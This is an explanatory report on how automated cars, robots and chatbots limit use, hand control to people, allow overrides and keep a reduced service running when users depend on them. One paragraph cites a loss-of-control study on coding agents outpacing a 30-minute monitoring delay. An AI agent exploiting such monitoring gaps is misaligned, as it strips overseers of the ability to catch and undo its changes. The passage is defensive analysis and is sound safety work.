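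But they had also learned how long they could ignore the road. Around the first-stage alerts, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first week and the fourth. Drivers also looked away more, did more things unrelated to driving, and let go of the wheel again sooner after an alert ended. Most of them silenced the alerts by nudging the wheel by hand, but in 14% of cases they rolled a dial on it, and in 3% they used a knee or another body part. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), its president, David Harkey, blamed what the system had taught drivers. He said that people who learn that paying attention means nudging the wheel will do exactly that.

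False alarms probably contributed. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Each of these alarms took only a few seconds of the driver's time, as supporters of mild warnings would expect. Over a month, though, a driver might get hundreds of them, and each one is practice in making the alert go away, which could become a reflex.

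The sample is too small to say how common this is. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lock-outs, so the fall in lock-outs may largely reflect that person's learning. Nobody in the study drove without alerts, so it is hard to separate the effect of the alerts from growing comfort with the automation. Mueller and colleagues coded the drivers' behaviour only around the alerts and did not measure crashes. Shorter lapses should be safer, but as IIHS points out, they can become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little.

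A companion study of 29 people driving a Volvo with a similar system suggests that comfort plays a part. All three groups of drivers ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more with the automation on than off, and two of the groups did so more in the second half of the month. The third group, whose version had updated attention reminders, did not become more distracted. But those drivers were already distracted more than 30% of the time, and the researchers could not say whether the update had made any difference.

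Later rules address some of these tricks. The amended UN regulation requires manufacturers to design against drivers tapping the wheel to silence a request, and requires cars to track drivers' eyes as well as their hands. Eye tracking is a better measure than steering force because looking at the road is at least part of the driver's job. But it could still teach drivers a new habit, such as looking up every four seconds.

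### Break reminders for chatbot users

OpenAI introduced break reminders for "long sessions" in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025 (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). A pop-up tells users they have been chatting for a while and asks whether it is a good time for a break. One of its two buttons reads "Keep chatting". OpenAI did not say how long a long session is, and it planned to keep adjusting when the reminders appear, so an outsider cannot test them as an inspector can test China's two-hour reminder.

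*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a study by OpenAI and MIT researchers that followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, and the safety researchers suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company took up the suggestion several months later, only after reports of serious harm to some users. The finding is evidence against the assumption that heavy use is mostly harmless, but it is an average, and people who are already struggling may use the chatbot more.

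In September 2025 OpenAI also added parental controls, which let a parent set quiet hours when a teenager's linked account cannot use ChatGPT. Quiet hours are a fixed limit that applies regardless of how the teenager has responded to earlier reminders.

Two US states require companion chatbots to give reminders. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both set a three-hour interval, but they differ in who gets the reminder and what it must contain.

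| | New York | California (SB 243) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the recurring reminder | All users | Users the operator knows are minors |
| When | At the start, and at least every three hours of continuing use | At least every three hours of continuing use |
| What it must tell them | That they are not talking to a human | To take a break, and that the chatbot is not human |
| Who can enforce the law | The state attorney general | People harmed by a violation, through the courts |

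New York's reminder is a disclosure and does not suggest stopping. California's reminder does suggest stopping, but it does not have to be shown to adults. Both states also require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The protocol depends on what a person writes, so it can apply in the first minute.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter approach in October 2025. As introduced, their GUARD Act relies on repeated notices for adults but bars companies from offering AI companions to minors. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are not human at the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes.

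None of these reminders leads to a second step, so a user can dismiss one every three hours indefinitely without the service changing. Tesla's strikeouts are a weak precedent for adding a second step, though a service could easily shorten sessions after, say, five dismissed reminders. A driver who ignores a request to watch the road is in immediate danger because nobody is watching it, but a chatbot user who clicks "Keep chatting" may be working on a tax return. A contented user has good reason to dismiss the reminder and a dependent user is likely to, so a dismissal does little to distinguish them.

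### Adding effort without blocking access

Designers can make a chatbot slightly harder to use, which researchers call design friction. This restricts people more than a message they can dismiss, but less than a lock they can't. Chen and Gero tested six kinds of friction on 24 people in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (August 2026). Each participant wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words: one with each friction, one with an ordinary chatbot and one with no AI. After each paragraph, they rated how strongly they felt the text was their own, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.00 with the ordinary chatbot and 4.71 without AI.

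| Friction | What changes for the user | Average ownership rating |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot replies only with questions | 4.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts need at least 20 words, and replies are about half as long as the prompt | 3.92 |
| Less is More | Each reply is one sentence | 3.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Replies stay visible for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| User Echo | The user drafts an answer before the chatbot gives one | 3.04 |
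| Hold Reveal | Replies are visible only while the user holds down four keys | 3.00 |

Most of the frictions also helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, recall averaged 0.38 with the ordinary chatbot, about 0.78 with Elenchus, and 0.88 for people who wrote alone. Friction that improves recall is more useful to someone at risk of losing a skill than a reminder that they have been online for three hours.

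Every friction raised workload and frustration. The average paragraph took 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. Writing with any of the six frictions took longer on average than writing with no AI, so for a short paragraph it would make sense to close the chatbot. A designer who wants people to keep their writing skills might welcome that. But people who can't manage the task alone, perhaps because they are writing in a second language, would have to accept the extra work and frustration.

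Some participants got around the frictions, as the Tesla drivers did with their alerts. One padded ordinary requests with strings of repeated letters to reach the 20-word minimum, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had already written. Hiding the replies also shifted people's effort to the interface. One participant described being preoccupied with the sudden loss of information when they should have been developing their ideas. The frictions worked best when the extra effort was part of the writing itself, as with Elenchus, where answering the questions meant working out an argument. By the same reasoning, eye tracking would be better than steering sensors in a car, because it requires drivers to watch the road, which they should be doing anyway.

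Chen and Gero applied each friction from the first message, so their results do not show how people would react if a familiar chatbot became harder to use after a threshold. Someone who had used it freely for months might take the change as a punishment. Chen and Gero had already dropped designs with long waits before a reply, partly because the waits might feel punitive.

Their tasks were also about writing, where more involvement is usually good, but it may not be with a companion chatbot. A lonely user who has to write longer messages and answer searching questions could put more of themselves into the conversation and become more attached. Friction that protects a skill could therefore make emotional dependence worse, so a provider would need to know which kind of dependence a user has before choosing what friction to add.

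## The case for handing control to a person

A two-hour timer gives the same reminder to a user in crisis and a user finishing a thesis. Someone who read both conversations could usually tell the two users apart. Supporters of handover therefore want a responsible person to decide what happens once the stakes or uncertainty pass a limit, and want the system to reach that person early enough for the decision to matter.

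The idea has a history in arms control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. In their account, control is meaningful only if people understand how the system reaches its decisions, can step in effectively when it goes wrong, and answer for the result. Governments broadly accept the principle but disagree about how to apply it. A company could satisfy a weak version by giving an employee two seconds to approve each decision, which would give the company someone to blame without making the system safer.

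### How a car asks its driver to take over

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out, second by second, how a car hands control to its driver. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car so that the driver can stop watching the road. The version in force since January 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h, up from 60 in the original. The car may use the system only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

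When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, which tells the driver to take over.

| Time after the demand starts | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Shows a picture of hands and a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, suspends films and other non-driving activities on its screens, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning stronger and includes one that the driver can feel |
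| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over, with hazard lights on |
| At standstill | Switches the system off until the driver next restarts the car |

The minimum risk manoeuvre stops the car in the least risky place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, and otherwise it is usually the car's current lane. The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

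For an event the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before it gets there, even if the driver never responds. If the car holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at the normal maximum, the distance it needs is

*d* = 10*v* + *v*² ÷ 8,

where *d* is in metres and *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 130 km/h that is about 524 metres, and at 60 km/h about 201. For roadworks or a load falling off a lorry, the car can issue the demand only when it detects the problem. It has to go on driving in the meantime, with emergency braking if necessary. After a severe failure it may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

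The car also checks throughout the trip that the driver is available to take over. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. To count as available, the driver must have met at least two criteria in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, moving their head deliberately or touching the controls. Otherwise, the car gives a distinctive warning and issues the demand at most 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds or more after the last sign of alertness before the car begins to stop, which is almost two kilometres at 130 km/h. The system is still driving during that time, whereas the same delay would be reckless in a car with ordinary driver assistance.

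The car normally ends a demand to take over only when the driver is holding the wheel and it has confirmed that they are attentive, for example from the direction of their gaze. A driver who deliberately steers or brakes hard enough while holding the wheel can take over without that check. When the system switches off, the car must not switch to a simpler mode that still steers or controls the speed. This rule addresses the danger in any handover that the driver thinks the car is still doing part of the driving. The car records each demand, its cause and how the system was switched off, so investigators can later establish whether the driver or the system was in control.

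The ten seconds are a legal minimum, and the regulation does not present them as the measured time a distracted person needs. The sequence works in principle because the car can cope if the driver never responds.

### New rules, and carmakers' second thoughts

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved common rules for automated driving systems, including those with no driver available to take over. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a "fallback user" from features that don't. A car that relies on a fallback user must check that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe,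 controlled state.

The rules exist both as a global technical regulation, which countries write into their own law, and as UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. Under a United Nations (2026) notice of 30 July, it would count as adopted after six months, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

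Some carmakers have given up, at least for now, on eyes-off systems that hand control back to the driver, which the industry calls Level 3. BMW introduced one in March 2024 for an extra €6,000 and has dropped it from the facelifted 7 Series, citing limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes-Benz, the only carmaker to have offered Level 3 in the United States, has also halted its programme. TimesLIVE's *Carmakers advance ‘eyes-off’ driving as safety and liability concerns grow* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Stellantis shelved its own project, while Ford, General Motors and Honda still plan eyes-off systems. Mercedes intends to return with an upgraded version in a few years. DeMattia reports in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that the hands-free system it is bringing to US highways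 that year requires the driver to supervise. China, however, has approved its first Level 3 cars, from Changan and BAIC, according to Ta Nea's *«Κενό γράμμα» η υπόσχεση για αυτοκίνητα χωρίς οδηγό έως το 2028* (2026).

Most of the reasons the companies gave were commercial, so the retreat is weak evidence that handover is dangerous. But the commercial problem comes partly from the safety conditions. The German systems worked only in good weather, on approved motorways and, until recently, at no more than 60 km/h. S&P Global (2026) reports that they regularly deactivated and failed to meet customers' expectations. Narrowing the permitted conditions gives the system fewer hard situations to handle, but the car then reaches the limits of those conditions more often and has to call the driver back each time. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (TechInsights, 2026) describes BMW's handover problem as "managed rather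 than solved".

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina cited in Ta Nea, thinks it may make more sense to skip handover and go straight to cars that never need the driver. He points out that a Level 3 car that reaches its limits must keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer. A car that can already stop itself safely is some way towards never needing the driver, though stopping on a motorway is much easier than finishing the trip.

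### Escalation from a chatbot to a person

China's Measures come closest to requiring chatbots to hand over to a person, because providers must contact a guardian or emergency contact when a user's life is at risk. Latham & Watkins explain that providers must ask for that person's details in advance, in the service agreement. If a user shows extreme emotions but is not in danger, the provider must generate calming content and encourage them to seek help. Parents can also receive safety alerts and see summaries of their child's use.

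The December 2025 draft went further, requiring a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly threatened suicide or self-harm. The final Measures appear to omit this requirement. Latham & Watkins' article-by-article summary mentions no human takeover, so providers seem free to let software continue these conversations.

Staffing costs may help explain why a duty to have a person take over is hard to keep. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. If a trained person spent half an hour with each of them, the company would need about 15,000 full-time staff. A smaller companion service would need far fewer, but it would still have to cover nights and several languages.

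OpenAI has involved people more sparingly. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), it said ChatGPT directed people who expressed suicidal intent to crisis lines, such as 988 in the United States. Human reviewers looked at conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and could refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. It was also considering an opt-in feature that would let ChatGPT reach a contact the user had chosen.

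The parental controls OpenAI added a month later do involve a person in some self-harm cases. If the system detects possible signs of acute distress in a teenager's linked account, trained staff review them and can alert the parents by email, text message or phone notification. The New York and California laws on companion chatbots require a referral to crisis services but no human review.

Few of these measures transfer control as ISO/IEC define it. Someone who receives a crisis-line number still has to call it. An emergency contact who gets a phone call can talk to the user or go to their home, but usually can't direct or stop the chatbot. Under the abandoned Chinese takeover duty, a person would have taken over the conversation itself, much as a driver takes over the steering from an automated car.

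The car regulation is also clearer about what happens until a person responds. The car keeps driving for at least ten seconds and then stops. For a chatbot, someone has to decide whether it keeps talking after the provider calls the emergency contact, and what happens if the contact is asleep. Latham & Watkins' summary mentions no deadline for an answer and no second person to try. Ending the conversation would be the closest equivalent to stopping the car, but it could leave a suicidal user alone in a crisis.

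### The power to override

All of these handovers begin when a system detects something, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly concerned with what people can do on their own initiative. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and remain aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

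Even a stop button that worked instantly would not meet the requirement if the system had no safe way to halt.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists, such as managing road traffic or the water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Even then, Article 14 will cover only some of the systems discussed here. An ordinary companion chatbot is not on the high-risk list, and the EU regulates cars largely through its vehicle-approval law.

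Engineers can use a design pattern, a reusable solution to a common problem, to build much of what Article 14 requires. *AI Mode Switcher*, a pattern from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, lets the user turn the AI component on or off at any time. In critical situations, an expert can approve or override a decision before the system carries it out. A fallback mechanism can return the system to its state before a decision, and a built-in guard keeps the AI off outside predefined conditions. In one of CSIRO's examples, a staff member on a self-driving Baidu minibus can switch to manual driving by braking.

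CSIRO acknowledges that performance with the AI switched off depends on the quality of the non-AI alternative, which may be poor if nobody has maintained it. Repeated switching can also disrupt a system that works in real time. The power to reverse a decision is also limited, since an operator can cancel a booking but can't undo the effect of a message that a distressed user has already read.

### Which role the person should have

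An operator who can only interrupt an AI system has a different job from one who must approve its actions in advance. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) sets out four roles for people who oversee AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport.

| Oversight mode | What the person does | Where they suggest using it |
|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing during routine operation | Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds |
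| Human on the loop | Monitors, and can interrupt or take over | Predictive maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approves high-impact actions before they happen | Restoring service after a failure |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation | Crises and disaster recovery |

Their criteria include the complexity of the task, the consequences of an error, the time available and the mental load on the operator. These can conflict. A power failure that spreads across a grid has very serious consequences, which is a reason to require a person's approval, but it spreads too fast for anyone to give it. So a person has to exercise judgement earlier, by setting the limits within which the system may act alone.

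Sharma and Pursiainen expect one system to switch between several of these modes. They do not assume that human control guarantees safety. In a crisis, stress and too much information narrow people's attention, just when the AI is most likely to fail because the situation is unfamiliar. An operator who receives forty alerts in a minute probably has real control over very few of them, despite being formally in charge.

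### Why a design needs both handover and override

A system can hand over control only if it detects that it has reached its limits. If a car's cameras mistake the white side of a lorry for the sky, the software detects no problem and the car issues no transition demand. Only someone who is watching can catch that error, and they need an override to act on it. But an override doesn't help if a driver has fallen asleep or a chatbot user doesn't want to stop, so in those cases the system has to start the change.

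Under Regulation No. 157, firm pressure on the brake or accelerator triggers a transition demand, so starting an override also starts a handover. The driver can take over the steering, but only by applying enough force for long enough to rule out accidental input. The car may also reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. This is an exception to the statement in the regulation's introduction that the driver can override the system at any time.

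How easy an override should be to use depends on what the person takes on by using it. A robot's stop button should work even when someone hits it carelessly, because a needless stop does little harm. But a car should not hand over the steering because the driver's knee bumped the wheel. Leaving a chatbot conversation should be as easy as stopping the robot. Switching off a safeguard that the user set up when they were in a better state of mind should probably take more effort.

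### Who should receive control from a dependent user's system

Handing control to a person assumes that they are fit to take it, and dependence can make that assumption false. A companion app that asks a dependent user whether to continue leaves the decision to the person whose judgement is in doubt. Under Regulation No. 157, a car whose driver is unavailable stops itself rather than relying on the driver or a passenger to take control.

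For a child, a parent or guardian is the natural choice. They have legal authority, and the Chinese Measures also give them controls over the service. But some children turn to a chatbot because of what is happening at home, and an automatic alert could put them in danger. Human reviewers would have a chance to notice this before an alert is sent, though they may miss it if they see only a few messages.

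Adults have a stronger claim to privacy, so it makes sense to let them choose the recipient while they are well. A friend chosen this way is more likely than a stranger to know whether five hours of use a day is unusual for them. But the friend may be unavailable at three in the morning and may not know what to do. A crisis counsellor has the training but no continuing relationship with the user. Crisis lines are also meant for emergencies, so they are a poor place to send someone whose dependence has grown slowly over a year. The provider's own staff can restrict the service immediately, but their employer may earn more if the user stays.

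The right person to take control depends on the situation. In an emergency, a provider could connect the user to a crisis service and keep a trained person in the conversation until the counsellor answers. If a user is slowly becoming dependent, the provider could notify a friend the user had chosen and let that friend apply limits the user had agreed to beforehand.

When people depend on an AI system because they have lost a skill, control should go to someone who still has it. A hospital whose doctors have come to rely on software to read scans needs a named colleague on call who still reads them unaided, because the nearest doctor may not be able to take over. The on-call doctor also needs the authority to overrule the software and enough time to look at the scan.

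## The case for keeping a reduced service running

Supporters of reduced service argue that stopping a system people depend on is itself a hazard, so greater dependence calls for a better fallback rather than a quicker shutdown. For example, if a hospital's scan-reading software stops and the hospital calls in a colleague to read the scans, patients have to wait until the colleague arrives. Supporters want the software to keep doing a smaller, safer part of its job in the meantime.

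Aviation engineers had to think this way early, because an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 flight in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The pilot couldn't respond to the recorded voice telling him to pull up, or to his instructor, flying nearby, who ordered him three times over the radio to recover. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Shutting down instead would have killed him, because there was nobody to hand control to.

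### A simple controller in reserve

The F-16's rescue system is an example of run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks a system while it operates and replaces its commands when they become dangerous. In one well-known version, the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system. It performs well, but nobody can prove that it is safe, so the design includes a simpler controller that engineers have verified, though it performs less well. A decision module monitors the system and its surroundings, and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still bring the system back to safety.

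The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". He later illustrated it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unverified sorting program runs first, with a time limit. A small checker then tests whether the result is in order and no items are missing. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. The user always gets a correct answer, usually quickly.

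A flight command is harder to check than a sorted list, because the ideal command at a given moment may be unknown. The decision module only has to check whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft after the command. If it could, the module accepts the complex controller's command. Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software should stay within the range that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been flying for over 25 years.

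ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269, 2021) turned the idea into a standard for unmanned aircraft. It calls the simple controller a recovery function, which may either bring the aircraft to a safe stop or keep it flying with fewer functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the revision, explain the reasoning behind it in *ASTM F3269*. Wherever the complex controller is meant to operate, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designers must build it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. The monitor and the recovery function must also meet the level of assurance that the complex controller's job would normally require.

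This coverage rule is aviation's most useful contribution to the argument about dependence. When people begin to use a writing assistant for medical questions, or a chatbot as their main confidant, they extend the range in which the product operates. The rule would require the provider to have a fallback for the new use or to discourage it.

### How early the backup has to take over

A system can be within its limits and already beyond help. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything, but it is going to. If a car can brake at *a* metres per second squared and the wall is *d* metres away, its speed must not exceed

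*v* = √(2*ad*).

With braking of 8 metres per second squared, two feet of road is enough to stop from only about 7 miles per hour.

Engineers call a state recoverable if the backup can take over in that state and keep the system safe from then on. Which states are recoverable depends partly on the backup. A car with better brakes can safely go faster at the same distance from a wall, so its decision module can leave the complex controller in charge for longer. A better backup therefore protects people when they lose the full service and also lets them keep it for longer.

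The remaining question is when to switch. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, give a rule for robots that check their state at regular intervals. The robot switches if the worst possible change before the next check could make its state unrecoverable. The same reasoning covers any delay. Let *M* be the margin, meaning the distance left before the state becomes unrecoverable. Let *r* be the fastest rate at which the margin can shrink, and *T* the total time needed to detect the problem and switch. When the backup takes effect, the margin may have fallen to

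*M* − *rT*.

This has to stay above zero, so the system must switch while *M* is still greater than *rT*.

Suppose a delivery robot is heading for the edge of a loading dock at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and detection and switching together take 0.5 seconds. The robot can travel 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre before the backup acts, so it needs a margin of at least 1 metre. The margin doesn't include braking distance. If the backup brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs another metre to stop, so detection and switching must begin at least 2 metres from the edge. If the delay doubles to 1 second, that distance rises to 3 metres.

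A designer who forgets one part of the delay will set the threshold too low. The 2017 edition of ASTM's standard included the time to process the sensor data, the time to decide, the time before the recovery function begins to act, and the time the recovery takes, along with a safety buffer.

If the dock robot returned to its complex controller as soon as it had slightly more than 1 metre to spare, it could flip between the two controllers several times a second. To avoid this, Mehmood and colleagues multiply the threshold for switching back by a number greater than one. With a factor of three, the robot would need more than 3 metres to spare before the complex controller took over again. Using different thresholds for leaving and entering a mode is called hysteresis.

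Too much caution also reduces performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a system will switch to its backup too early if engineers underestimate what the backup can recover from. Their design keeps several simple controllers in reserve and works out what each can handle in the current conditions. On a robot following a path, it protected a controller trained by imitation and kept the system safe when the researchers introduced faults. The decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time between the robot's commands.

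The rule also applies to systems that don't move. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) models an AI company that uses coding agents internally, with safeguards drawn from published documents. One concern was that a 30-minute monitoring delay is long relative to how fast the agents act. If an agent can make two changes a minute, it can make 60 before anyone notices a problem. The company would have to be able to undo at least 60 changes or slow the agent down.

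### Machines that fall when the power goes off

Cutting the power to a robot arm bolted to the floor is usually a good response to danger. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so it falls without power. As it falls, a robot 1.7 metres tall can hit someone standing 1.7 metres away, and a worker who presses the stop button out of fear may cause the robot to fall on them.

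Safety standards do not yet fully cover self-balancing robots. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, and that the main standards for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around. ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In mid-2026 it was still a committee draft. Novanta, a component maker that takes part in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover humanoids in homes.

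A reduced mode for such a robot might be to stop work, crouch and only then switch off. Under the recoverability rule, its battery would always need enough charge to do this. If the robot needs half a second to detect the failure and respond, and two seconds to crouch, it must keep at least 2.5 seconds of power in reserve. This requirement would have seemed strange earlier in robotics, when an emergency stop was supposed to work by removing power.

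### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they cross. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than staff could answer them, and taxis waited in the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain testified that the taxis coped well early on, but that the requests overloaded staff as the blackout continued into the evening.

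City officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably overstates the number of cars, because one car could stop several times and Waymo's whole fleet, spread over five metropolitan areas, was only a little over 2,500.

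SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times, that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that the cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

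Such a queue can grow quickly. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask for help will wait five minutes for an answer. The same workers could keep up on an ordinary evening, when only a few cars need help at once.

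The coverage rule counts a remote worker as a fallback only while one is free to answer. The power cut increased the need for help across the whole city at once, so the cars lost this fallback when they needed it most. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies autonomous vehicles, considered this a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

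Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, brought them back to their depots in waves, and resumed service a day later. It could have given the order to park when the queue reached a set length. In the invented example, suppose the company wants no car to wait more than two minutes, which limits the queue to 80 requests. If new instructions take three minutes to reach the fleet, the queue can grow by 60 requests in that time, so Waymo would have to act when the queue reached 20.

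The company chose a different remedy. Jain told the city that Waymo can now inform the whole fleet of a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Unusually, this mode change gives the cars more freedom when conditions get worse. Waymo's reason is that waiting had become more dangerous than crossing. The 7,000 crossings only partly support that, because the cars asked for help at the junctions where they were least certain. A good record everywhere else is weak evidence of how they will do at those junctions without help.

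Robotaxis have also gotten stuck for reasons other than dark traffic lights. During the Fourth of July fireworks in 2026, several stalled in traffic lanes among the crowds, and some reportedly ran out of battery. Tow trucks took three to four hours to remove some of them, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. A robotaxi's reduced mode therefore has to include getting out of other people's way. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the state to require companies to keep disabled cars out of traffic lanes and adapt their service during emergencies.

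### When the whole service goes down

Waymo's passengers in San Francisco lost the service entirely twice in November 2026. The company paused it on 18 November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later it paused the service again, this time before the rain arrived. The mayor had announced the second pause the evening before (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

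Both of Waymo's pauses were sensible for road safety, but they left passengers without the service in bad weather, when a taxi is most useful. Most people could take a bus or call a driver. Someone who can't drive and has arranged their hospital appointments around a car that always came is operationally dependent on the service and loses more when it stops. The second pause was better for that person because an evening's notice is enough to book something else. A reduced service would have been better still. For example, Waymo could keep a few cars on streets that don't flood, or pass essential bookings to a taxi firm with human drivers.

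An office can be dependent in the same way if its staff write, translate and program with one AI model. When the provider has an outage, all the staff lose the tool at once, along with any suppliers and customers who use it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that an initial failure of AI in critical infrastructure can spread far beyond its origin, because power and communications networks depend on each other. An office is less tightly connected than a power grid, but it has the same reason to check what its backup relies on. A second chatbot in the same data centre will probably fail with the first.

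Sha's design deals with this by requiring that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one. For an office, the simple part might be a small model on its own computers, or a folder of standard letters that somebody keeps up to date. Neither would match the usual tool, but the staff could still answer urgent post.

### What a reduced chatbot could offer

One of Sha's examples, a morphine pump, is closer to a companion chatbot than an aircraft is. After major surgery, a patient can press a button on the pump to get more morphine. Nobody can verify that the patient will press it sensibly, but the pump as a whole must still be safe. These pumps normally withhold a dose requested too soon after the last one, and they do not end the treatment because someone pressed too often.

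Providers already use some comparable measures for chatbots, though mostly for reasons that have nothing to do with dependence.

| Design | What the user keeps | In use or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Export of chats and memories | A record to read or take to another service | In use: ChatGPT users can download their chat history |
| Notice period | Time to prepare | In use in places: Anthropic has promised developers at least 60 days before it retires a model |
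| Smaller model | The same service with weaker answers | In use for heavy users: OpenAI moved free users to a smaller GPT-5 model once they reached their limit |
| Basic version during outages | Essential functions only | Businesses can arrange it with a second provider; for companion apps it is a proposal |
| Plainer persona | The same knowledge and memory, with less warmth | ChatGPT users can choose a plainer style; an automatic change at signs of dependence is a proposal |
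| Gradual wind-down | Shorter sessions until a final date | Character.AI used a version for minors in 2025; a personal schedule for a dependent adult is a proposal |

Character.AI's wind-down for minors lasted about four weeks and was the same whether they had used the app for a weekend or for two years.

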